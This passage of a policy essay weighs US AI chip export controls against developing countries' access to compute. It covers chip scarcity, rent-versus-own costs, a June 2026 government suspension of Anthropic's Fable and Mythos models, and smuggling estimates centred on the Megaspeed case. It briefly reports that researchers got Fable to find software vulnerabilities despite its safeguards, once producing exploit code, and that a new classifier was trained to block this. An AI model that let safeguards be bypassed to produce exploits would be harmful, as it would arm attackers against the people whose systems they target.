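Defenders can also argue that the controls on China leave more chips for everyone else. Chipmakers cannot quickly increase their output, because new factories and packaging lines take years to build. In the short run, Nvidia can therefore sell the chips it cannot sell in China to buyers in other countries, such as Kenya.

The logic is right, but the benefit to poor countries is probably small. Suppose Nvidia makes a million chips, Chinese companies would have bought 200,000 of them, and developing countries other than China buy 2 per cent of the rest. If the freed chips go to the remaining buyers in the same proportions, those developing countries get 4,000 more, and nearly all the other freed chips go to American cloud companies and other rich buyers. Refusing to sell to China would also lower prices somewhat for the remaining customers, but in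 the longer run Nvidia will order fewer chips if it expects to lose its Chinese sales.

American politicians have used the same scarcity to argue for putting American companies first. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said in September 2025 that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use". He was supporting the GAIN AI Act. The draft at the time would have given American buyers priority over buyers in all other countries, including allies. If chips are that scarce, sales to American companies also leave fewer chips for Kenya.

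A rule like that could harm developing countries even where BIS approves every licence. A Kenyan university would have to wait until no American buyer wanted the chips it had ordered, which might take years when demand exceeds supply. A legal priority would also add to the advantage that large American cloud companies already have because they order in bulk and far ahead.

The version that the Senate passed in October 2025 was narrower. According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, it applied to companies seeking licences to sell advanced chips to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, sellers would mainly have had to certify that American buyers had been given the right of first refusal, that there was no backlog of American orders, and that the export was not expected to create one. This version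 would have posed little threat to Kenya, India and Brazil, and might even have freed some chips for them.

Critics nevertheless saw the bill as a return to the diffusion rule. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that the act would revive some of the rule's key features, and objects that it would cover even older chips. The comparison fits the September draft much better than the Senate's version, because the diffusion rule's caps fell mainly on countries that nobody regarded as adversaries.

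Congress has not enacted the bill. The Senate attached it to the annual defence act, but the House version did not include it. The final act left it out, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) had reported was likely. Senator Jim Banks introduced it separately in November 2025, aimed at countries under an American arms embargo, and it was still not law in June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). BIS's January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to China do include a priority for American customers, but those conditions do not apply to sales elsewhere.

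In December 2026 Congress was close to adopting a different set of measures. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip bills to the new defence act, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
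- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

Faisal doesn't mention a right of first refusal for American buyers when describing these bills. The Overwatch Act would also free few chips for poorer countries in the near future, because China already cannot normally buy Blackwell chips and Nvidia has stopped selling it H200s.

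## Can cloud and model access replace owning chips?

A country that cannot buy enough AI chips can still use somebody else's, much as most companies use electricity without owning a power station. Defenders of the controls often argue that this is good enough. How well the comparison holds depends on whether the country rents chips or sends requests to a model that an AI company runs.

### Calling a model, renting chips and owning them

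A customer who rents chips can run almost any software on a computer in somebody else's data centre. A Nigerian university could train a model there, adapt an open-weight model to Hausa, or examine a model's parameters to find out why it gives bad farming advice. A customer who rents access to a finished model can only send it text over the internet and get text back. The parameters stay on the supplier's machines, so the university could not examine them or keep a copy in case the supplier withdraws the model.

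| | Calling a finished model | Renting chips | Owning chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapt an existing model | Only if the supplier offers it | Yes, if it is open-weight | Yes, if it is open-weight |
| Inspect the parameters | No | Yes, if it is open-weight | Yes, if it is open-weight |
| Keep data in the country | Only if the supplier runs the model there | Only if the data centre is there | Yes |
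| Who pays for idle chips | The supplier | The supplier, unless the customer reserved them | The owner |

Calling a model is the cheapest way to start. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the most capable models of late 2026. A ministry that answers 1,000 questions a day, at 300 tokens per question and 500 per answer, would pay about $22 a day. A national chatbot answering 50 million such questions a day would cost $1.1 million a day. Running the same service on an older open-weight model would take about 450 rented chips, or about $32,000 a day at $3 per chip per hour. The answers would be much worse, and cheaper models are available to call, but the difference in cost explains why heavy users want chips.

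Whether universities should rent or buy chips depends mostly on how many hours the chips are in use. Suppose a group of universities needs 64 H100s. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At $40,000 per chip, the universities would need $2.56 million. In this example, they borrow that sum at 15 per cent over five years, spend $150,000 a year on staff and repairs, and pay 24 cents an hour per chip for electricity. They could instead rent each chip at $3 an hour, within the range that cloud companies advertised in 2025, and pay only for the hours they use.

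| Share of the time the chips are busy | Renting, per year | Owning, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $170,000 | $930,000 |
| 30 per cent | $500,000 | $950,000 |
| 60 per cent | $1,010,000 | $990,000 |
| 90 per cent | $1,510,000 | $1,030,000 |

Owning chips costs the same as renting them when they are busy about 59 per cent of the time. That threshold rises to 93 per cent if the rental price is $2 an hour and falls to 43 per cent if it is $4.

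Renting is much cheaper than buying for a single project. The eight H100s for the 15-day language project would cost about $8,600 to rent, compared with $320,000 to buy. The case for buying is much stronger for a national service with steady traffic day and night.

### The case for American-run clouds

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the defenders' case most fully in its advice to the Commerce Department on promoting AI exports. It points out that hardware deals, especially for new data centres, can take years to produce anything useful, whereas a cloud company can often serve new customers from an existing data centre. The company can also wait to build in a country until it has enough customers there. IFP warns against building ahead of demand, citing a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, from Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, that has reportedly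 stalled.

Renters can also move to newer chips whenever a supplier installs them. An owner with a five-year loan is still paying for old chips after several better generations have come out. In June 2025 Amazon cut its on-demand price for H100s by about 44 per cent. Its customers benefited immediately, but anyone who had just bought H100s to rent out faced a much cheaper competitor.

Cloud and model access appeal to American officials mainly because they offer more control than chip sales. A cloud company can check who its customers are, keep records of how they use its chips and cut off anyone who misuses them. Once a buyer has the chips, the seller can do none of this. The supplier of a finished model can monitor use even more closely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests for help with cyberattacks. It also keeps Fable customers'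 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the blocks.

This is a serious argument for letting poorer countries rent freely even if the United States restricts what they can buy. A Brazilian who rents 500 chips from Amazon cannot smuggle them to China. But whoever can cut off a smuggler's access can also cut off a hospital's. IFP also openly counts it as a commercial advantage that cloud services tie American companies' success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". This supports the critics' objection that developing countries would remain customers. IFP recognises the problem, and warns that most countries want American technology without depending on America for it.

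### Dollar bills, distance and data law

Cloud companies usually set their prices in dollars, so a customer's costs in local currency can rise even if the price does not. Nigeria's currency fell from about 460 naira to the dollar in mid-2023 to about 1,500 a year later. A start-up's monthly cloud bill of $10,000 would have risen from about 4.6 million naira to about 15 million. Imported chips are also priced in dollars, but the buyer pays for them once, so a later devaluation does not raise their cost unless the buyer borrowed in dollars.

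Distance from a data centre is a problem for only some uses of cloud computing. Nairobi is about 6,300 kilometres from Frankfurt, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 63 milliseconds to get there and back, and real cables take a longer route. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer won't notice the delay, but a factory that needs an instant response has to keep its computers nearby. Large datasets are also slow to upload, and ten terabytes of medical scans would take more than nine days over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

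Renters can also find that the chips they want are unavailable. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that some cloud regions have very few GPUs of a given type, which limits how many customers can use them or how large a model they can train.

Data law is a harder limit. India's central bank, for example, has required payment companies since 2018 to store their payment data only in India, so they cannot keep it on a rented server in Singapore. IFP proposes building American-run data centres inside such countries and offering confidential computing, which uses the hardware to protect data while a chip processes it. That may satisfy a rule about where data is stored, but under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel US companies to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad. Fable's 30-day retention rule creates a similar problem for a hospital that must not leave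 patients' records with anyone else.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Dependence on the supplier's government was largely a theoretical worry until mid-2026. On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defending against cyberattacks. Anthropic switched off both models three days later.

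Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the discovery made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order to suspend access a misunderstanding over a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

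The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States, with no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

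The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public comment. The department had never used one against all foreigners worldwide, though Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

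Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. This second ground is an odd basis for cutting off civilian users such as a bank in Nairobi.

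Both grounds also depend on counting the use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's advice since 2009. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. An American customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order struck down.

The department loosened the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but did not mention Fable. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The order ended on 30 June, 18 days after it began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department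 terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards so that officials can test them before release.

American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure were the first to get Mythos back. On 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its foreign partners. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported on 6 July that India's IT ministry was building its own means of testing critical software instead of waiting for Mythos.

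### Reactions abroad

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that politicians in Europe and elsewhere were alarmed by their dependence on American AI, and that many people described the order as a "kill switch". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports proposals in India for a national fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year. The head of Sarvam, an Indian AI company, told people not to mistake access for ownership, according to Business Today (2026).

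American officials assured India that they would not abruptly deny it access to AI, according to press coverage collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). The assurance has some value, but Indian companies cannot enforce it.

Africa was less exposed when the order came because, as Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council points out, few institutions there had come to rely on such new models. But African governments learned of the order from the news like everyone else, and most have almost no AI infrastructure of their own. If a later order cut off something they used every day, they would have no substitute and little to bargain with.

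### How much does one shutdown prove?

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks the talk of a kill switch was mostly wrong. The US government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users. It had no obvious legal power to stop Americans from using an American model, so it turned to export law, which applies to foreigners. On this reading, the government was trying to enforce AI safety with the wrong legal tool. Christakis notes in *The Anthropic episode* that Europe has long favoured such safety measures in principle. He still objects to the secrecy, the rush and the use of nationality to judge danger, since the order applied to a French security expert but not to an American criminal.

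Christakis is persuasive about the shutdown but less so about how it ended. The June exemptions mainly helped American organisations. Once the government has written a rule about foreigners, it can restore access for its own citizens while everyone else waits, whatever it originally intended.

Critics should be careful about using the episode against renting chips, because a Kenyan company running an open-weight model on Amazon's servers would have lost nothing in June. But Mayer Brown warns that if BIS can treat the use of a model as an export, it could claim authority over many other cloud services. In November BIS restricted rentals to Chinese companies, though it did so through licences for the chips in the data centre. It has not cut off ordinary cloud customers in Kenya or Brazil.

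The eighteen-day ban was short, but it was a very long outage for a cloud service. A cloud contract that promises 99.9 per cent availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, and the ban lasted nearly 50 times as long. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped in the middle of a task. Those that could switch to one of Anthropic's older models got worse results for three weeks. A hospital summarising its notes could probably tolerate that, but a team defending a power grid might not, especially since attackers keep their own tools when the US government restricts Anthropic's.

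Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the length of the ban matters less than the discovery that it was possible. A government can withdraw an online model without notice, customers usually have no claim for compensation, and the supplier cannot fix the problem because it is not a technical fault. They add that the United States can choose whom to let back in, and could ask countries to limit their cooperation with China in return.

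Critics compare cloud and model access to GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. This led even its European allies to spend billions on Galileo, their own satellite system.

But the comparison with GPS can also support the defenders. Most of the world relied on GPS without building its own navigation satellites and came to little harm. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong reason to keep foreign customers connected. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole industry. The events in June showed that Washington will override those interests, but may change its mind within weeks. One case is not enough to estimate how often this will happen, but it justifies planning for an interruption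 of several weeks, which few customers had done.

### American clouds and local rivals

The November 2026 rule exempts American-owned companies, so it affects who owns the data centres that people in Malaysia or Brazil can rent from. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American one have each built a hall in Johor for 5,000 H100s. If the Malaysian company waits six months for its licence, it loses about $53 million in rent, assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour and is in use 80 per cent of the time. By then, some of its customers will probably have signed long contracts with its rival.

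No figures yet show whether this is happening, because the rule is too new, and quick licence approvals would remove most of local companies' disadvantage. Even without the rule's help, American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States as of 2025 and directly operated more than a quarter of the sites, according to IFP. Local companies may adapt by building data centres and leasing them to American cloud companies that own the chips. A local operator could also avoid needing a licence by selling itself to an American company.

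A Malaysian student who needs ten chips for a weekend may not care who owns them, and could pay less if American companies build more. For users like her, the exemption strengthens the defenders' reply that renting is good enough. Local companies that wanted to own the business lose out, as do governments that hoped for some independence from Washington. Abdillahi warns that nearby servers would not fully protect customers from another order like the one in June, because American jurisdiction generally covers the technology and the company wherever the hardware is.

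### Owned chips still need foreign suppliers

Buying the chips does not end this dependence. Business Today (2026) reports that the Indian company Sarvam trained its leading models on thousands of imported H100s with Nvidia's software. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Sovereign AI Index, in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. The index concludes that countries building data centres to avoid American clouds mostly end up relying on another part of the American supply chain.

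Chips also break. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, the owner of 1,000 chips would have about 60 such faults a year, and would need the manufacturer to do many of the repairs.

Owning chips does give a government time to adapt. A ministry with its own chips and a downloaded open-weight model could have worked normally through June. If the United States stopped supplying it, its chips would fail one by one and its software would slowly go out of date, but it would have months or years to find an alternative.

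Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries without frontier AI companies to own enough computing power to run models for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure, and to give up on training frontier models. They put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Buying is also cheaper for essential services because they run all day and keep the chips busy, whereas renting is cheaper for intermittent research projects. At $40,000 each, 1,000 chips would cost $40 million. A government in Brazil or Indonesia that followed this advice would need an American licence to import the chips.

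## Would looser controls spread AI capability to rivals?

Smugglers bring AI chips into China despite US export controls, and Chinese companies rent many more in neighbouring countries. Defenders of the controls conclude that looser rules for third countries would give China more computing power. Whether they are right depends as much on who diverts the chips as on how many are diverted.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

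*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gives the most detailed estimate of how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

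Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch estimated the trade from both ends. At the export end, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion, that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, and arrived at an estimate of about 530,000.

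The estimate of smuggled chips depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch's figures imply that the allegations came to roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents after Epoch reduced the alleged total. The estimate is about 165,000 if investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling and 1.3 million if they detect 10 per cent. Epoch considers both rates possible.

American newspapers had found dozens of dealers in China selling banned chips. Epoch estimated that there were likely between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each likely selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and multiplied the two. After a similar calculation for 2025 and an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, its estimate was about 700,000 chips. The two estimates are close, but their ranges are so wide that agreement was likely anyway.

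| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These are not three independent measurements. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

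Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, since smugglers in Malaysia have good reason to mislabel the chips, while importers in China have little reason to hide them because Chinese law does not forbid their sale. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the largest smuggling indictment, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 chips. But two countries' trade statistics rarely match, and goods that only passed through Malaysia could account for part of the difference.

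Two cases, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the US server maker of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but they explicitly state only that $510 million worth arrived.

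### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that started in 2023. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, and that Nvidia had located Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of them. Nobody has publicly accounted for the remaining 50,000 or so. They may be in China, or in a warehouse or data centre that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

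According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The same month, American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges against the company in their statement.

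Other searches also raised suspicions. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. In early 2026 Indonesian police, at the FBI's request, searched Megaspeed's subsidiary in Jakarta. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) cites a single anonymous senior official, who said police found no GPUs and that nobody seemed to have unpacked the racks. The same official said investigators believe much of Megaspeed's hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet.

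Nvidia's Blackwell chips have turned up in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes loan documents in which one Chinese firm offered a rack of 72 chips as collateral and another listed a Blackwell server at the site. But *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte, and that the firm that pledged it says it has only ordinary commercial ties with Megaspeed. The documents are good evidence that banned chips get into China, but not that Megaspeed took them there.

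Reuters has since reviewed records of 110 contract approvals at Megaspeed in 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of deals (AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). Some of the largest deals involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. At nearly $3.5 million each, these are probably 72-chip racks, so the order would include about 32,000 chips. The order was part of an agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China. Reuters found no sign in the records that hardware had gone to China, and could not tell from them who used the computing power.

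Unlike smuggling, renting out chips was mostly lawful until November 2026, although rules from 2023 restricted shipments of chips that someone else acquired on a Chinese company's behalf. Megaspeed may therefore have been a smuggler, a front for Chinese buyers, a largely lawful rental business, or some combination of these.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company says that it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. Publishing the full results could settle much of the dispute. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

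Governments have so far acted on suspicion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that when BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies in November, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. Singapore's prime minister said that his government had investigated Alice Huang and found no basis for prosecution, but was still investigating Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The police had nonetheless warned her and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

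Defenders of the controls have a good argument even if Megaspeed turns out to be innocent. Megaspeed, a new company, bought 136,000 highly sought-after processors, and American officials still haven't said publicly where they all are. Had Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia needed licences at the time, BIS would have had to approve the orders before the chips left. But a rule requiring licences only for buyers of more than, say, 1,000 chips would have given BIS the same opportunity.

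### Renting chips in South-east Asia

Epoch's figures cover only chips that physically entered China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this computing power comes from Chinese-made chips and remote access. A second ChinaTalk analysis reached almost the same total by estimating demand for computing power, though its author says the estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

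Chinese companies pay large sums for this access. Reuters reported that Apex alone had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in South-east Asia. The 700 megawatts of Malaysian data centre capacity serve the Chinese market, by industry accounts. They could power about 440,000 H100s, two-thirds of Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity, but some of the capacity is probably idle or used for ordinary cloud services.

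Renting computing power may therefore matter about as much to China as smuggling chips. It happens mainly in a few countries with big data centres, and BIS can now control it by licensing facilities that serve Chinese companies. A small university cluster in Indonesia adds almost nothing to the computing power that Alibaba can rent.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models are only slightly behind the best American ones that the public can use. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He calculated that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

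The gap varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. American companies keep some of their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, so the full gap is probably larger than comparisons of public models suggest.

Critics can reasonably argue that a three-month US lead over Chinese companies is too small to justify four years of controls that burden dozens of other countries. Defenders can answer that the lead is small because the controls leak, so the United States should tighten them. The size of the lead fits both views because nobody knows what it would have been under different rules. Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead without any controls, or they might be a year behind if nobody could evade them.

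Moonshot's expectations give some idea of how much the leaks help it. According to The Business Times, the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose each new Moonshot model appears three months behind the frontier. With six months between releases, Moonshot's lag would grow from three months to nine before the next release, averaging six. With a year between releases, the lag would grow to 15 months, averaging nine. Losing its overseas chips would then put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, and more if each release was also weaker.

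This forecast supports restricting what Moonshot can rent, though it comes from only one company. Chip controls do much less about the other ways Chinese developers catch up. They can read published research and train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Matching an existing model is also cheaper than being the first to build it.

A comparison of the best models also leaves out how widely each country can use them. If ChinaTalk is right, China has access to about 14 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. That is enough to train excellent models, but Chinese companies can serve fewer users and run fewer experiments than their American rivals. The controls probably limit how much AI China can run more than they limit how good its models are.

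Export controls are much less able to keep chips away from a particular military laboratory. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites New York Times reporting that the Chinese army sought Nvidia chips for units that work on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A laboratory that needs 50 chips can probably find them among the hundreds of thousands already in China, regardless of whether a university in Brazil needs a licence to buy its own.

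### Would restricted countries buy from China instead?

Some opponents of broad controls worry more about losing American influence than about fairness. Commentators at Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment have warned that countries unable to count on American chips may turn to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the same argument against the diffusion rule in February 2025, citing how quickly China had spread its 5G telecoms equipment. A country that builds its data centres around chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, also trains its engineers on Huawei's software. Switching back might then be expensive, and the country's purchases would help fund Huawei's development of better chips.

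China has few chips to spare, however. IFP estimates that its output of AI chips was 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025 and would be 1 to 2 per cent in 2026, and that Huawei would not have a chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic, calculating that SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, could make tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) a year if it devoted all its most advanced production lines to Huawei's Ascend processors. But a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to produce in quantity. Huawei's foreign customers would also have to compete with Chinese companies, which rent chips in Malaysia partly because they cannot get enough at home.

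Confirmed foreign sales of Huawei's AI chips are hard to find. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI processors, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later and Huawei said it had sold none there. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand but had not concluded a deal. BIS had warned in May that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules because Huawei probably relied on American technology to make them. A country waiting for an American licence may therefore take a legal risk if it buys Chinese chips instead.

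The strategic critics' warning is premature for large data centres, but it could come true sooner for small government clusters. If China made 150,000 H100-equivalents in a year and exported a tenth of them, those 15,000 would make little difference to Malaysia's data centre industry, but they would be enough to give 15 governments 1,000 each.

Chinese open-weight models already offer a much easier alternative to American technology, and they often run on Nvidia chips. A Kenyan start-up that runs Kimi on a rented American server depends on a Chinese developer for its model and American companies for its hardware. The popularity of Chinese models is therefore poor evidence that countries are abandoning American chips.

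A single server can hold even a very large published model. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has about a trillion parameters. At four bits each, these take up about 500 gigabytes, which would fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s. Once a developer publishes a model like this, chip controls can only limit how many copies a government or company has the hardware to run.

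Defenders of the controls see Moonshot's publication of its models as a way for dangerous capabilities to spread, and licences for Brazil do nothing to stop it. For countries that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the published models are a useful fallback. But Moonshot could stop publishing new versions, and a hospital would find it hard to check a model for hidden flaws. Chinese models may also follow their government's line on political subjects. A country that worries about this could use Ergo, but it would be about three months further behind.

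The same dependence means that tighter controls on China could hurt poor countries that need no licence. If Moonshot took a year instead of six months to publish its next model, users in Nairobi would wait six months longer for it. Defenders may think the delay is justified if it slows down China, but any estimate of the controls' harm to developing countries should include it.

### Small buyers and large ones

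The leakage argument is strong for shipments of thousands of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, especially when the buyer is new or has few customers outside China. Those countries have the data centres that Chinese companies want to rent, and the Megaspeed investigation extends across the region. Brazil does not appear in the Megaspeed evidence, and BIS has published no evidence that chips leak from there. The Brazilian government's supercomputer would be a large purchase, so some check on where the chips end up is reasonable, but there is little evidence for treating Brazil like Malaysia.

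The argument that looser controls would spread AI capability to rivals is weak for small purchases almost everywhere. Only three cases in Epoch's list involve fewer than 500 chips, and together they total about 147 H100-equivalents, or 0.05 per cent of the total for all cases. But small cases are probably the least likely to attract investigators, and reporters found many dealers in China who sold dozens of chips a month. If 70 dealers each sold 30 a month, that would be about 25,000 a year. Nobody knows how many of the dealers' chips came from small foreign buyers rather than from large shipments that smugglers had split up.

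Small buyers do not look dangerous even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. If 500 universities and hospitals in the restricted countries each imported 64 H100s without a licence, and a tenth of the chips leaked to China, China would gain 3,200, about 0.5 per cent of Epoch's central estimate for smuggling through 2025. The greater danger is that a smuggler would split a large order among many front companies, so a small-order exemption would have to count all purchases by the same owner together and exclude buyers who cannot be identified.

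Small orders are also the ones Huawei can fill most easily. It would struggle to supply 50,000 chips to a data centre in Johor, but it could probably supply 100 to a ministry in Laos that was tired of waiting for an American licence.

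## Guaranteeing access in exchange for safeguards

Some writers accept that the United States and its allies will keep controlling AI chips, but propose that affected countries get assured access to chips, models or computing power if they adopt agreed safeguards against misuse and diversion. They take the idea from nuclear energy, where governments have traded access for inspections since the 1950s.

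### Nuclear promises and what came of them

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers share peaceful nuclear technology with the rest of the world. Under the resulting Atoms for Peace programme, the United States supplied research reactors to more than two dozen countries that agreed not to use them for weapons. One of these, at the university in what is now Kinshasa, became the first reactor in Africa in 1959. Two of its fuel rods later disappeared, and in 1998 Italian police recovered one of them from the Mafia.

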